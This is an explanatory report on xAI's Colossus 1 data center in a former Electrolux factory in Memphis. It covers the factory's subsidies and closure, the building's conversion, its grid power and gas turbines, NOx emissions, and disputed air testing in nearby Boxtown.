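# The former Electrolux factory in Memphis that houses xAI's Colossus 1

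## The factory and its conversion into a data center

Colossus 1 is an artificial intelligence data center in a former factory at 3231 Paul R. Lowry Road, in an industrial park in southwest Memphis, Tennessee. Electrolux, the Swedish appliance maker, built the factory and made ovens and ranges there until 2022. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the Grok chatbot, leased the empty building in March 2024 and filled it with computers for training AI models. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, acquired xAI in February 2026 (the business has since gone by the names SpaceXAI and SpaceXSI) and bought the building that May. The current user is Anthropic, a competitor that develops the Claude models and has contracted for all of the site's computing capacity.

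Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), the city-owned utility, delivers power to the site. MLGW gets its electricity from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power producer that must approve very large new loads. These loads are usually measured in megawatts (MW), or millions of watts. xAI has also run turbines on the site that burn natural gas to generate electricity. They emit nitrogen oxides (NOx), which help form ground-level ozone, the main ingredient of smog. The Shelby County Health Department issues air permits in Memphis, and the appointed Memphis and Shelby County Air Pollution Control Board (the Air Board) hears appeals against its decisions. The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) has led the legal challenge to the turbines on behalf of the NAACP, a civil rights organization, and Young, Gifted & Green, an environmental justice group. Many of the objectors live in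 Boxtown, a historically Black neighborhood about a mile from the site.

### The Electrolux years

Electrolux announced the Memphis plant in December 2010, a day after saying it would wind down a factory in L'Assomption, Quebec. Electrolux (2010) listed lower costs first among its reasons for the move, which also included Memphis's labor pool and freight connections and the company's existing cooking-appliance plant in Springfield, Tennessee. Kevin Scott, who ran the North American appliance business, said "extensive support" from state, city and county officials had made the decision clear-cut.

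*The Commercial Appeal*, the Memphis daily, spent months investigating that support and counted $188.3 million in known subsidies, according to a summary by IRE (2011), an association of investigative journalists. The full sum remained unknown because the state government and TVA refused to disclose exactly what they were giving. Officials had also signed away the right to recover most of the money if Electrolux missed its job targets. The package included a 15-year property tax abatement and a $95 million state cash grant, as the Tri-State Defender later reported. In return, Electrolux promised 1,240 jobs within five years of opening.

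The plant ran from late 2013 to June 30, 2022, though accounts often say 2012 to 2020 because of plans that slipped. Electrolux had meant to start moving production there in mid-2012, but it did not announce until November 12, 2013 that the first ranges had recently come off the line (Electrolux, 2013). The factory had cost $266 million instead of the $190 million first announced. Some sources give the start as 2014, probably because politicians toured the plant at a grand opening some months after production began (Associated Press). On January 31, 2019, the company said it would close the plant and invest $250 million in Springfield, and Risher (2019) reported that day that production would probably continue through 2020. Electrolux (2023) gave the 2022 end date when it sold the building.

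When Electrolux announced the closure, the factory employed about 530 people, less than half the number the company had promised. Risher, however, wrote that the plant had created more than 1,000 jobs. The day after the announcement, Electrolux agreed to pay taxes on the property. The company described the closure as a consolidation of its US production, but the US Department of Labor's *Certification Regarding Eligibility To Apply For Worker Adjustment Assistance* (2022) found that wall-oven production had shifted abroad, which made the laid-off workers eligible for federal aid.

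### Why xAI wanted an empty factory

Electrolux took more than a year to sell the building. A buyer agreed to pay $82.5 million in October 2022. That December, Electrolux (2022) disclosed that the buyer had asked for more time. The buyer later withdrew, citing changed financial circumstances. In December 2023, an affiliate of Phoenix Investors, a Milwaukee firm that renovates and re-lets old factories, paid $35 million for the 785,000-square-foot building on 217 acres and about 580 acres of additional land. Phoenix Investors (2023) advertised the site as "ready for its next manufacturer."

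The next tenant was xAI, which leased the factory in March 2024 and moved in early that June, according to *Former Electrolux facility to house one of the world's largest supercomputers* (Ritter and Kirk, 2025). The parties did not disclose the rent. In February 2025, Musk said that suppliers had quoted 18 to 24 months for a new data center and that a delay that long "means losing is a certainty," so xAI looked for a vacant factory in good condition (NewsNation, *Elon Musk finally reveals ‘why Memphis’ for xAI supercomputer*). It reportedly considered eight locations around the country.

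The Electrolux plant was barely ten years old and already had heavy electrical feeds, a cooling tower and full air conditioning, which a data center needs and which take a long time to install. It was also zoned for industrial use, so Memphians could not use zoning restrictions to keep the data center out, as residents elsewhere have done.

### How Memphis found out

The Greater Memphis Chamber, the city's chamber of commerce, announced the project on June 5, 2024, six weeks after work on the site became visible in satellite images. Its chief executive, Ted Townsend, would not name the location, citing "global security concerns." Michigan Public's *How Memphis became a battleground over Elon Musk's xAI supercomputer*, an NPR investigation from that September, reported that the chamber, Mayor Paul Young and representatives of the utilities had known beforehand. MLGW officials who received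 briefings had signed nondisclosure agreements. City Council members told NPR that they heard the night before the announcement or that day, and Yolanda Cooper-Sutton, whose district includes the factory, learned of the project from the evening news.

No elected body had to vote on the project. Electrolux had needed government approval for its subsidies, but xAI asked for no tax incentives, and ProPublica found that this freed the project from review by public bodies. The chamber says a private business had no obligation to seek comment from the community. It gave xAI a dedicated five-member support team and hosted at least 12 invitation-only meetings about the project, but none that were open to the public. KeShaun Pearson, the president of Memphis Community Against Pollution, told NPR that xAI had treated residents as "not even valuable enough to have a conversation with."

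### The conversion

The factory houses servers built around graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. Training a large model requires thousands of GPUs to share the work and keep exchanging results, so the network matters almost as much as the chips. The supercomputing engineer Glenn Lockwood pieced together the first phase's layout from company statements and a filmed tour. xAI divided the floor into four halls, each with about 25,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Each server holds eight GPUs. Every GPU has its own 400-gigabit-per-second Ethernet link to the others through three layers of switches, and each server has one more link for other traffic. Dell supplied about half of the racks and Supermicro the rest. Lockwood also mentions rumors that the four halls were not designed to run as a single system.

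A Supermicro rack holds 64 GPUs, which fans alone would struggle to cool. A unit at the bottom of the rack circulates liquid through metal plates on the hottest parts, and a heat exchanger in the rear door absorbs heat that the plates don't.

Musk said that the project took 122 days "from start to finish," ending over the Labor Day weekend of 2024. If it ended on September 2, it started on May 3. *Colossus 1*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of data centers, is the best outside check and dates construction partly from satellite images. A new road was visible on the site on April 24, 131 days before September 2. Musk's figure is therefore at least nine days short if roadwork counts as the start, and about right if the start is counted from slightly later. Measured from the March lease, the project took between five and six months. All of these durations are well under the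 18 months or more that xAI had expected a new building to take.

The end date is harder to check. Epoch AI estimates that capacity quadrupled in the three weeks before September 2, but its estimate draws on company disclosures as well as images, and a photograph of a roof cannot show how many chips are running underneath. Nvidia has also said that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived, but that interval covers only the first machines put into use, so it is weak evidence of when all 100,000 chips were running.

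xAI kept adding chips for another year. Epoch AI measures the growth in H100-equivalents, which express the computing capacity of different chips as a number of H100s, and in IT power, the electricity that the computers themselves use, without cooling and other overhead.

| Date | H100-equivalents | IT power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 11, 2024 | 25,000 | 35 MW |
| September 2, 2024 | 100,000 | 139 MW |
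| February 17, 2025 | 200,000 | 278 MW |
| July 22, 2025 | 276,000 | 340 MW |

The last increase came from 30,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. Epoch AI counts each as about two and a half H100s, so the site's roughly 230,000 physical chips are equivalent to 276,000 H100s. Epoch AI lowered its estimate to 209,000 for September and October 2025, while xAI was rebuilding the cooling system and a third substation was not connected. It raised the estimate back to 276,000 from November. It estimates the installation's capital cost at $12.9 billion.

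### Cooling water and the unfinished recycling plant

That rebuilding changed how the site gets rid of its heat. xAI had relied heavily on air-cooled chillers, refrigeration machines that use fans to blow heat away. By September 2025 it was replacing them with large cooling towers, and by February 2026 the towers did all of the cooling. Cooling towers shed heat by evaporating water, so the site now depends more on its water supply.

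In 2024, MLGW expected Colossus 1 to need a million gallons of water a day at full capacity. The nonprofit Protect Our Aquifer put this at about 3 percent of the pumping capacity of the local wellfield, which also supplies drinking water. MLGW said the demand would not reduce water availability. But its forecast assumed a 150 MW site, and the computers alone now use more than twice that much power, so the site may well need more than a million gallons a day.

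xAI's answer was a recycling plant, at a planned cost of $80 million, that would clean wastewater from a nearby city treatment works and pipe it to Colossus 1, a TVA power plant and a steel mill for cooling. The City Council approved the sale of 13 acres for it in February 2025, for $820,000. xAI's *Why we chose Memphis* promises that the plant will spare the aquifer about 4.745 billion gallons a year. That works out at 13 million gallons a day, far more than Colossus 1 was supposed to use, so most of the promised benefit would have to come from the plant's other customers.

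Construction of the water recycling plant began in October 2025 and stopped within months. Hardiman reported in *The Daily Memphian*'s *XAI water recycling plant on indefinite pause* that xAI and TVA could keep drawing billions of gallons from the aquifer during the pause. Musk wrote that the company had to finish Colossus 2, its second Memphis data center, first, and "then we will build the water recycling plant." The city had little power to make the company finish the plant. Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* reported that local officials had never secured a binding agreement, and that the city attorney conceded at a council meeting that Memphis was relying on "goodwill and corporate partnership." At the same meeting, the director of Protect Our Aquifer said that finishing the plant would cost another $100 million. On November 20, 2026, city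 officials confirmed that work would restart in January, according to *The Daily Memphian*'s *After delays, officials confirm construction of SpaceXSI’s wastewater-treatment plant will resume*.

### Jobs and taxes

The job promises were modest for an investment of this size, and they varied. In 2024, MLGW cited 300 jobs but did not make clear whether they were permanent. At the time, xAI was advertising 37 positions, most of them in California. The chamber later estimated 500 high-paying jobs, and xAI promises "hundreds of permanent jobs" across Memphis and the rest of Tennessee. Data centers need few people to run them. Microsoft told NPR that it employs about 50 per facility, so a figure in the hundreds probably includes jobs at xAI's other sites in the area.

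Taxes are the stronger argument for the project. Companies that come to Memphis typically negotiate property tax cuts of up to 75 percent, and Young says xAI asked for none. The chamber forecast tens of millions of dollars in city and county property taxes in the first year and as much as $100 million in 2026. xAI says it has already provided tens of millions since March 2024. There appears to be no independent count of the taxes paid or the jobs filled. A city ordinance reserves 25 percent of the property tax from the company's facilities, up to $100 million, for public projects within five miles of two of its sites.

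### A new owner and a new user

In May 2026 a SpaceX subsidiary bought the building and its 217 acres for $185 million, as Phoenix Investors (2026) announced and CoStar News' *Musk's rocket firm buys Memphis data center for AI projects* (2026) confirmed from public records. Phoenix's affiliate had paid less than a fifth of that in 2023 for a purchase that also included the 580 extra acres. The 2026 price is about 1.4 percent of Epoch AI's estimate of the data center's capital cost.

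xAI had by then stopped training its main models there. On May 6, in Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, the company announced that it would use all of the capacity at Colossus 1, which it described as more than 300 MW and over 220,000 GPUs. SpaceX's stock market filing, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted, gives a price of $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, for capacity at both Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Anthropic's own filing sets a ceiling of $84.5 billion for the SpaceX contract, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). Neither company has published a separate price for the Memphis factory site.

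Accounts differ on why SpaceX rented its first data center to a competitor. Musk said that training had already moved to Colossus 2, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg account that engineers ran into delays when they tried to link the site with two other campuses more than 10 miles away, and that the aging network and mix of chip generations made the problem worse. These explanations could both be true, since such problems would be a good reason to move the training. Either side can end the agreements on 90 days' notice.

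## How the site gets its electricity

TVA's power travels to Memphis over high-voltage lines, and substations lower the voltage for MLGW's customers. Many neighborhoods can share a substation, but a data center as large as Colossus 1 needs its own.

Any customer who wants 5 MW or more must first pay for a study of how the new load would affect the rest of the system (MLGW, 2025). TVA's board must also vote on any load above 100 MW, according to the Memphis Flyer. Data centers of this size typically wait years for a connection. xAI applied for grid power and brought in its own generators while it waited.

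### The grid connection

When xAI arrived, the substation next to the factory could supply 8 MW, about 6 percent of what the first 100,000 chips would use. MLGW could enlarge this connection without a vote by TVA's board. MLGW's chief executive, Doug McGowen, told the City Council that the utility would raise the supply to 50 MW by August 1, 2024, at a cost of $760,000, WREG reported.

TVA's board approved 150 MW on November 7, 2024, but xAI could not use that much until it had a new substation. Fortune (2025) reported in January that the company was still running temporary generators while MLGW worked on xAI's first request. According to the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025), the first phase reached full operation on May 1, 2025, using 150 MW of grid power.

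According to MLGW's May 2025 breakdown, 142 MW of the 150 MW came through the new substation and 8 MW through the old one, so the 50 MW supply was a stopgap and not an addition to the 150 MW.

xAI also asked for a second 150 MW, which would bring the total to 300 MW. By May 2025, MLGW and TVA had finished their studies and another substation was under construction, but TVA's board had not yet voted. MLGW expected to deliver the extra power by December. Epoch AI, which calls this the third substation because it counts the old one, saw in satellite images from September 2025 that it looked complete but had no connection to the building. By February 2026, cables ran between the two.

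The site may therefore be able to draw 300 MW today, but there appears to be no public record of a TVA vote on the second request. The only publicly confirmed contract amount is 150 MW.

### Who paid for the connection

xAI built the first new substation at a projected cost of about $24 million, and MLGW was to take ownership of it, according to *xAI Colossus Memphis*, an annotated collection of documents on the site's permits and lawsuits. MLGW says the work was done "at xAI expense." But McGowen told the council that xAI would get the money back through a monthly "margin allowance" worth about $24 million in total. In effect, xAI lent MLGW the price of the substation, and MLGW repays it through credits.

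SELC called this a subsidy. It argued that ordinary ratepayers would help pay for millions of dollars' worth of infrastructure, both directly and through the credits, Data Center Dynamics reported. MLGW (2024) replied in a letter to TVA that xAI received no subsidies and paid prevailing rates. Data Center Dynamics also reported that taxpayers would pay for the $760,000 upgrade, while MLGW says the customer pays.

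Whether other customers lose money on the substation depends on how much MLGW earns from xAI after paying TVA for the electricity. The contracts might show that amount, but MLGW refused to give them to NPR, saying the requester was not a citizen of Tennessee.

xAI's electricity bills are public, at least in part. They came to more than $50 million in 2025, or an average of $4.5 million a month, according to The Daily Memphian's *From partial records to massive bills*. The whole margin allowance is therefore worth less than six months of bills, although most of what xAI pays presumably goes to TVA for the power itself.

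The bills also give a rough check on how much power xAI bought. At a constant 150 MW, xAI would have used about 110,000 megawatt-hours a month and paid about 4 cents per kilowatt-hour. At 300 MW, it would have paid about 2 cents, which is implausibly low for American industry. The bills fit a supply of 150 MW or less in 2025, but they don't show what happened after the third substation was connected.

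### The shortfall

Epoch AI's estimates of IT power show how far the computers' demand outgrew the grid connection. The last row gives two figures because the second 150 MW is uncertain.

| Date | IT power | Grid supply | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2, 2024 | 139 MW | 50 MW | 89 MW |
| February 17, 2025 | 278 MW | 50 MW | 228 MW |
| 2026 | 340 MW | 150 MW confirmed, 300 MW possible | 190 MW or 40 MW |

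The February row lists 50 MW because the new substation was not yet in full use, although TVA had approved the larger supply three months earlier.

These shortfalls are probably underestimated, since IT power excludes cooling and other overhead. Tom's Hardware cited an expert estimate that 100,000 GPUs need 155 MW, about 12 percent more than Epoch AI's figure for the computers alone. If the difference is overhead and the same proportion holds today, the site needs about 380 MW at full load. The current shortfall would then be about 230 MW with the confirmed supply, or 80 MW with the larger one.

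### The turbines that filled it

xAI made up the difference with gas turbines, which it leased from Solaris Energy Infrastructure, a Houston company, according to Recall's *How Elon Musk's AI Empire In Memphis Became A Cautionary Tale* (2026), a summary of a CNBC documentary. Portable models arrive nearly complete, so a company can install them much faster than it can build a power plant. A 16-inch gas main already ran along the road, and xAI paid for a larger connection to it. MLGW says it has no authority over the turbines, though its pipes supply their fuel.

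The best turbine counts come from the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), which used aerial and satellite images. By June 12, 2024, a week after the project became public, xAI had installed 16 turbines with a capacity of about 105 MW, according to a letter to Musk from Pallone (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Fourteen were 5.2 MW Caterpillar units and two were Solar SMT-130s of about 16.5 MW each. NPR counted at least 18 turbines that September.

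By April 2025, the site had reached its peak of 35 turbines, with a capacity of more than 420 MW. In its legal appeal of July 2025, SELC called the fleet "larger than some TVA power plants." Capacity had quadrupled since June 2024 while the number of turbines had roughly doubled, because xAI was adding bigger machines, including more SMT-130s and some large GE units. *xAI Colossus Memphis* has a table of the models on site at each date, but its row for February 2025 adds up to 34 turbines, so the table is more reliable for the types than for the exact numbers.

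The turbines' 420 MW capacity was far more than the shortfall in the table above. xAI may have wanted spare turbines for breakdowns and enough power for the chips it added that summer. But during one flight over the site, a thermal camera showed 33 of the 35 turbines apparently running.

In May 2025, the chamber said that xAI would remove some turbines over the next two months. About half would stay until the next substation was ready in the fall and then serve as backup. On June 15, a flight over the site found 26 turbines, including three new ones, and almost no drop in capacity, according to BOOM's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sued For Operating Gas Turbines Without Permits*. This is probably because xAI had mostly removed the small Caterpillar units while adding SMT-130s, each of which can replace three of them.

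On July 2, 2025, the Health Department issued a permit for 15 SMT-130 turbines, which together can generate about 247 MW. SELC said that at least 22 turbines were on the site that day, including at least 11 that the permit did not cover. xAI later removed the unpermitted turbines, according to Earthjustice's *NAACP Threatens Lawsuit Over xAI’s Unpermitted Gas Turbines in Mississippi*. Earthjustice is an environmental law group that has joined SELC in suing xAI over its Mississippi turbines, so it had no obvious reason to favor the company.

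### Why the site needs batteries

AI training strains generators because thousands of GPUs start and stop work together, so the site's demand can jump or fall by many megawatts in a fraction of a second. In August 2024, Musk told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the swings at Colossus were 10 to 20 MW and that "the electrical system freaks out about that." That is two to four times the full output of one of the Caterpillar turbines.

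A turbine's rotor, the spinning part that drives the generator, has to turn at a steady speed to keep the current at the right frequency. When demand jumps, the rotor slows until the controls add fuel, and when demand falls, it speeds up. Each correction changes the temperature and mechanical stress inside the turbine, and frequent corrections can wear it out early.

Volatile power demand seems to have damaged turbines at Colossus. For *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*, Malik (2026) interviewed more than three dozen power experts for Bloomberg. One unnamed expert said that turbines at Colossus had cracked and that batteries were installed to reduce the strain. SpaceX did not respond to Malik's request for comment. A single anonymous source is weak evidence, but others described similar damage elsewhere, including cracked turbines at much smaller data centers in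 Britain.

xAI's batteries are Tesla Megapacks, container-sized units made by Musk's car company. They charge when the computers' demand dips and discharge when it jumps, so the turbines and the grid see a steadier load. They can also keep the computers running through a short outage. The chamber put their capacity at 150 MW, which is how fast they can deliver energy. It did not say how much they can store, so it is unclear how long they could replace the grid supply.

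CNBC's July 2026 documentary goes further and presents the damage as the reason xAI turned to the grid. Owen (2026), in *xAI Got Permits for 15 Turbines and Ran 35*, quotes a speaker saying that the data center was "blowing out a lot of the natural gas turbines" and that "building stuff off grid didn't really work." Owen concludes that xAI had originally planned to do without the grid.

xAI had wanted a grid connection from the start, though broken turbines may have made it more urgent. McGowen had already described the plan for a 150 MW substation to the City Council before August 2024, when the data center was barely running. According to Recall's summary of the same documentary, xAI brought in turbines because TVA did not have enough power available when the company arrived.

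### What runs on the site today

Colossus 1 now gets its electricity from the grid and the 15 permitted turbines, and the Megapacks smooth the load. xAI had also placed solar panels next to the building by June 2026. Nobody has published how much each source contributes.

According to the documentary, the turbines and batteries are there in case TVA asks the site to use less grid power. That is plausible only if xAI is getting much more than 150 MW from the grid. With the computers at full load, the site would need to run 12 to 14 of its 15 turbines if it got 150 MW from the grid, but only three to five if it got 300 MW. TVA's decision therefore affects the air in Boxtown as well as the grid, but the record of that decision is missing.

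### Would Memphis run short of power?

In December 2022, MLGW imposed rolling blackouts during several days of extreme cold. When xAI arrived 18 months later, SELC and local groups feared that such a large new customer would make another shortage more likely. SELC said 150 MW was enough for 100,000 homes.

The critics also doubted that xAI would stop at 150 MW. In December 2024, the chamber announced that Colossus would grow to at least a million GPUs, ten times the original number. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, an advocacy group, called this a "bait & switch" and estimated the added load at a third of the city's peak demand. If the added load is about 1,000 MW, that estimate implies a peak of roughly 3,000 MW. The 150 MW that TVA approved for the factory site would then be about 5 percent of the peak, and 300 MW would be about 10 percent.

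Most of the expansion took place outside the former Electrolux factory. TVA connected Colossus 2 to its high-voltage grid in November 2026, and Musk put the connection at almost 1,000 MW (Voltgrid News, *SpaceX Colossus 2*, 2026).

MLGW first told critics that it had no choice but to serve xAI. MLGW (2024) explained in a fact sheet that the law bars it from refusing service that a customer can reasonably demand and that it can provide. If it discriminated between customers, TVA could cancel its supply contract. Jeff Lyash, then TVA's chief executive, made a similar argument after the board's vote: "We have an obligation to serve, so our answer will always be yes." But he added that TVA could decide when to provide the power and on what conditions (Louisville Public Media, 2024), so the duty to serve left room to delay xAI or limit its use.

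MLGW also said that existing customers would notice no difference. Its study found that one transmission line needed an upgrade before the site could take 150 MW, and that the local network could then handle the load. This answers only part of the objection, since the 2022 blackouts happened because TVA did not have enough power, and a stronger line in Memphis would not have helped. MLGW acknowledged in its fact sheet that TVA would have to generate more electricity to serve xAI.

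The main protection against another shortage is an agreement, known as demand response, that requires xAI to use less grid power when demand is high. MLGW had urged TVA's board to make this a condition of approval, and all three parties signed. Hardiman's *TVA board to vote on powering xAI* cited a person familiar with the company's thinking who said that xAI planned to cut its load to zero if the grid was under stress. If xAI does this, Colossus 1 would add little to a shortage like the one in 2022.

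How well this works depends on terms that xAI has not published, such as how quickly it must respond and for how long. xAI can keep its computers running on batteries and turbines while it uses less grid power, but the turbines may then release more exhaust near Boxtown. In summer, that could happen on hot afternoons when smog forms.

Demand response also doesn't address the rapid swings in the load, which can disturb equipment elsewhere on the grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards, reviewed data centers with more than 33,000 MW of combined capacity. It found that about three quarters of the computer models used to represent them did not capture these swings properly, Malik reported. This is a reason to be less confident in a finding of "no impact," though it doesn't show that the Memphis studies were faulty. The Megapacks should reduce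 the problem.

The effect on household bills is hard to trace. xAI pays the normal industrial rate, and MLGW said the extra electricity sales would bring the city $500,000 a year. But TVA serves customers across seven states, so if it has to build power plants for data centers, much of the cost could fall on people outside Memphis. Local bills could therefore stay stable even if xAI were not covering the full cost of supplying it.

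So far, there appear to be no public reports of a blackout caused by Colossus 1 or of a rate increase that MLGW or TVA has attributed to it. But there is no public account of how often TVA has asked xAI to cut its power use or how much the company cut, so it is hard to tell whether the agreement would protect Memphis in another severe freeze.

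## What the turbines emitted and what was measured around Boxtown

### Boxtown before xAI

People freed from slavery settled Boxtown after the Civil War. The neighborhood now has a median income of $37,000, according to TIME's 2025 report *We Are the Last of the Forgotten*. Estimates of its distance from the former Electrolux factory range from one to three miles, probably because they measure to different parts of the neighborhood.

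Industry came to the area in the 20th century. An oil refinery, a steel mill, a wastewater plant and TVA's gas-fired Allen power plant now operate nearby. A sterilization plant in South Memphis released ethylene oxide, which causes cancer, for decades until it closed in 2024.

xAI's critics often say that the cancer risk in South Memphis is four times the national average. The figure comes from Jia and Foran (2013), in *Air toxics concentrations, source identification, and health risks*, who sampled the air every six days from June 2008 to January 2010. They calculated that 13 carcinogens in it would cause about 23 extra cancers per 100,000 people, against 5 nationally. These are estimates of the risk from breathing the air, not counts of people with cancer, though TIME called the result a cancer rate. Vehicles and other mobile sources accounted for 57 percent of the risk and industry for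 14 percent. The samples all came from one location, probably in Riverview, a neighborhood almost seven miles from the factory. They are good evidence that southwest Memphis had bad air long before xAI arrived, but they are now more than 16 years old.

Asthma was already common in Memphis, which TIME reported ranks second in the country for asthma-related emergency visits and seventh for asthma deaths. The Asthma and Allergy Foundation of America opposed xAI's permit on the grounds that NOx and particulates make asthma worse in a region that already has too much of it (AAFA, 2025).

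### What residents noticed and how xAI answered

Easter Knox, 76, who has lived in Boxtown for five decades, told TIME that she started smelling gas in 2024 and stopped opening her windows. "It smells like rotten cabbage early in the morning," she said. At a hearing on xAI's permit in April 2025, Alexis Humphreys, 28, asked, "Why can't we breathe at home?" That July, she had her first severe asthma attack in 15 years.

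The timing fits xAI's arrival, but a smell or an asthma attack is hard to trace to one source. Sulfur compounds often smell of rotten cabbage. Gas companies add them to natural gas so that people notice leaks, but refineries and sewage works near Boxtown release them too.

xAI's local representative, Brent Mayo, told the April hearing that its permanent turbines would make it "the lowest-emitting facility in the country." Those turbines were to have pollution controls. The temporary ones did not, as a representative of the Greater Memphis Chamber acknowledged to MLK50 (2025), a Memphis nonprofit newsroom.

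### How a gas turbine pollutes

A gas turbine burns fuel in compressed air. Air is mostly nitrogen, which normally does not react with oxygen, but in the hottest parts of the flame the two combine to form NOx. Formaldehyde forms when methane burns only partway, often because the flame is too cool or the gas and air are poorly mixed. This happens most when a turbine is starting up or running at low power. Engineers can reduce NOx by making the flame cooler, but cooling it too much increases formaldehyde and carbon monoxide.

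Selective catalytic reduction (SCR) removes NOx from the exhaust. The system sprays in ammonia and passes the mixture over a catalyst, where the ammonia and NOx turn into nitrogen and water. For nitric oxide, the main component of NOx in the exhaust, the reaction is:

4NO + 4NH₃ + O₂ → 4N₂ + 6H₂O

SCR removes less NOx during startup because its catalyst has to be hot to work. It also removes little formaldehyde, which requires a separate oxidation catalyst.

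### How much the turbines could emit

Regulators compare plants by their potential to emit, the most that a source could release in a year at full operation within its legal limits. If a turbine has no limit on its hours, the calculation is:

potential to emit (tons per year) = emissions at full power (pounds per hour) × 8,760 hours ÷ 2,000 pounds per ton

The groups that appealed xAI's permit estimated that its 35 turbines could emit 1,000 to 2,100 tons of NOx a year, the Tennessee Lookout (2025) reported. The permit limits the 15 permanent turbines to 87 tons in any 12-month period, according to *xAI gets permits for 15 natural gas generators at Memphis data center*.

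| Turbines | Capacity | Potential NOx per year | NOx per MW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearly 20, August 2024 | about 100 MW | 130 tons | 1.3 tons |
| 35 without controls, April 2025 | about 420 MW | 1,000–2,100 tons | 2.4–5 tons |
| 15 permitted, with SCR | 247 MW | 87 tons | 0.35 tons |

Per megawatt of capacity, the uncontrolled turbines could therefore emit about 7 to 14 times as much NOx as the permitted ones. The permitted turbines should be far cleaner than the ones they replaced, but Mayo's claim can't be literally true, because a data center that runs entirely on grid power emits almost nothing on site.

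The estimate for August 2024 comes from a letter by a Memphis coalition (2024) that included SELC. Per megawatt, it is about half the lowest estimate for 2025. The coalition believed that the smaller turbines produced 2.5 MW each, while later inventories listed 5.2 MW models. These estimates depend heavily on identifying the turbine model correctly and on the manufacturer's emissions figures.

Nobody measured either the 87 tons or the 1,000 to 2,100 tons. The higher figures assume that all 35 turbines ran at full power all year, but xAI had that many for only a few months. If the turbines generated just enough to cover the shortfall of about 228 MW in February 2025, and their emissions were proportional to their output, they would have emitted NOx at a rate of roughly 540 to 1,140 tons a year. That is still at least six times the permit limit for the 15 permanent turbines.

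The 87 tons of NOx is a legal limit. Actual emissions could be much lower if xAI uses the turbines only as what the Greater Memphis Chamber calls "secondary emergency backup," or higher if the controls fail. The permit also allows 94 tons of carbon monoxide, 85 tons of volatile organic compounds, 73 tons of particulates and 9.8 tons of formaldehyde a year. In 2026, CTC Property LLC, the xAI affiliate that holds the permit, asked to cut the number of turbines from 15 to 12, according to the Shelby County Health Department's *Public Notice*. At the same rate per turbine, 12 could emit about 70 tons of NOx a year.

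A stack test, which samples the exhaust directly, would provide better evidence. The permit also requires xAI to keep at least five years of monitoring and maintenance records for its pollution controls. These could show whether the turbines perform as promised, but the public argument has mostly relied on calculated emissions.

### Images of the turbines running

Mayor Young said in April 2025 that only 15 turbines were in use. SELC's thermal images from that month show 33 hot turbines, which is strong evidence against his number, at least for when they were taken. The images don't show how much load each turbine was running at or how much NOx it released.

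The campaign group Oilfield Witness also filmed the exhaust with an optical gas imaging camera, which makes some invisible gases visible. Its imaging expert, Wilson, told Inside Climate News that the turbines produced "horrific amounts of pollution" (*In South Memphis, Elon Musk's Colossus Operated Gas Turbines Without Appropriate Permits*). DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows* also called the amounts enormous. But a video of a plume does not show how many tons of pollution it contains or how much reaches people's homes.

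### The city's air test

The city commissioned its own test from the firms EnSafe and SGS Galson. On June 13 and 16, 2025, they sampled the air for about 12 hours at City Hall, a church in Boxtown and a site in Whitehaven. They tested for ten pollutants, including nitrogen dioxide, formaldehyde and particulates. Young said the results showed "no dangerous levels" at any site, the Memphis Flyer reported. The city called the results "definitive and reassuring," though it also described them in its announcement as "only a snapshot in time."

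Krystal Pollitt, an epidemiologist at Yale, told MLK50 that the range of pollutants tested was "excellent" but the design was "just flawed." The church is east of the factory, and the wind was mostly from the south or south-southwest, so it would have carried the exhaust north of the church. Pollitt also objected that two days of testing were too few and that the testers had put the Boxtown equipment under a staircase, where the building could block the air.

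The wind objection is strong but incomplete. A west wind was blowing when the testers collected the first day's samples, so some exhaust could have reached the church by then. South to southwest winds are the most common in Memphis, according to the Shelby County Health Department's *2026 Ambient Air Monitoring Network Plan* (2026), so the test days were not unusual. If Boxtown is often upwind of the factory or to one side of it, a good study would also need monitors north and northeast of the factory.

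The equipment's limited sensitivity is at least as serious a problem. In Boxtown, every pollutant was below the lowest level the laboratory could reliably report. For nitrogen dioxide, that level was about 20 parts per billion, averaged over the day. The federal one-hour standard is 100 parts per billion, but an hour at 150 could have gone undetected if the rest of the day was clean. For particulates, the laboratory could report nothing below 31 micrograms per cubic meter, more than three times the annual federal standard for fine particles. The test is decent evidence that pollution in Boxtown was not very high throughout either of those two days, but it could have missed short peaks and particle levels that would be harmful over years.

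SELC's main complaint was that the city had not tested for ozone. A two-day ozone test would not have shown much either. NOx takes time to form ozone in sunlight, often while the wind carries it miles away. Close to the source, fresh nitric oxide can destroy ozone. Ozone readings in Boxtown could therefore be low even if the turbines were adding to smog elsewhere.

### Did the air improve after the turbines arrived?

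At the Air Board's hearing on the permit, xAI's lawyers said air quality had improved since the company installed the turbines. They cited the city's test and AirNow, a federal website that publishes air readings, according to the Memphis Flyer. The city's test can't show an improvement, because nobody had run the same test before the turbines arrived.

AirNow is not much better evidence for Boxtown. When the Health Department published its monitoring plan in May 2026, the website received data from three county sites, Edmund Orgill Park and Frayser in the north and Shelby Farms in the east. None was in southwest Memphis. All three reported ozone, but only Shelby Farms reported fine particles, and none sent it nitrogen dioxide readings.

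The particle monitor at Shelby Farms began reading too high after a software update in October 2023, and the Health Department did not replace it until December 17, 2024. Published particle levels could therefore have fallen after the turbines arrived simply because the county had installed a better instrument.

Ozone remained above the federal standard of 0.070 parts per million. The standard applies to a three-year average of each year's fourth-highest daily reading, which was 0.073 at Shelby Farms for 2023 to 2025. This doesn't show that xAI made ozone worse, because nearly half of the period came before the turbines and ozone also depends on weather and regional emissions.

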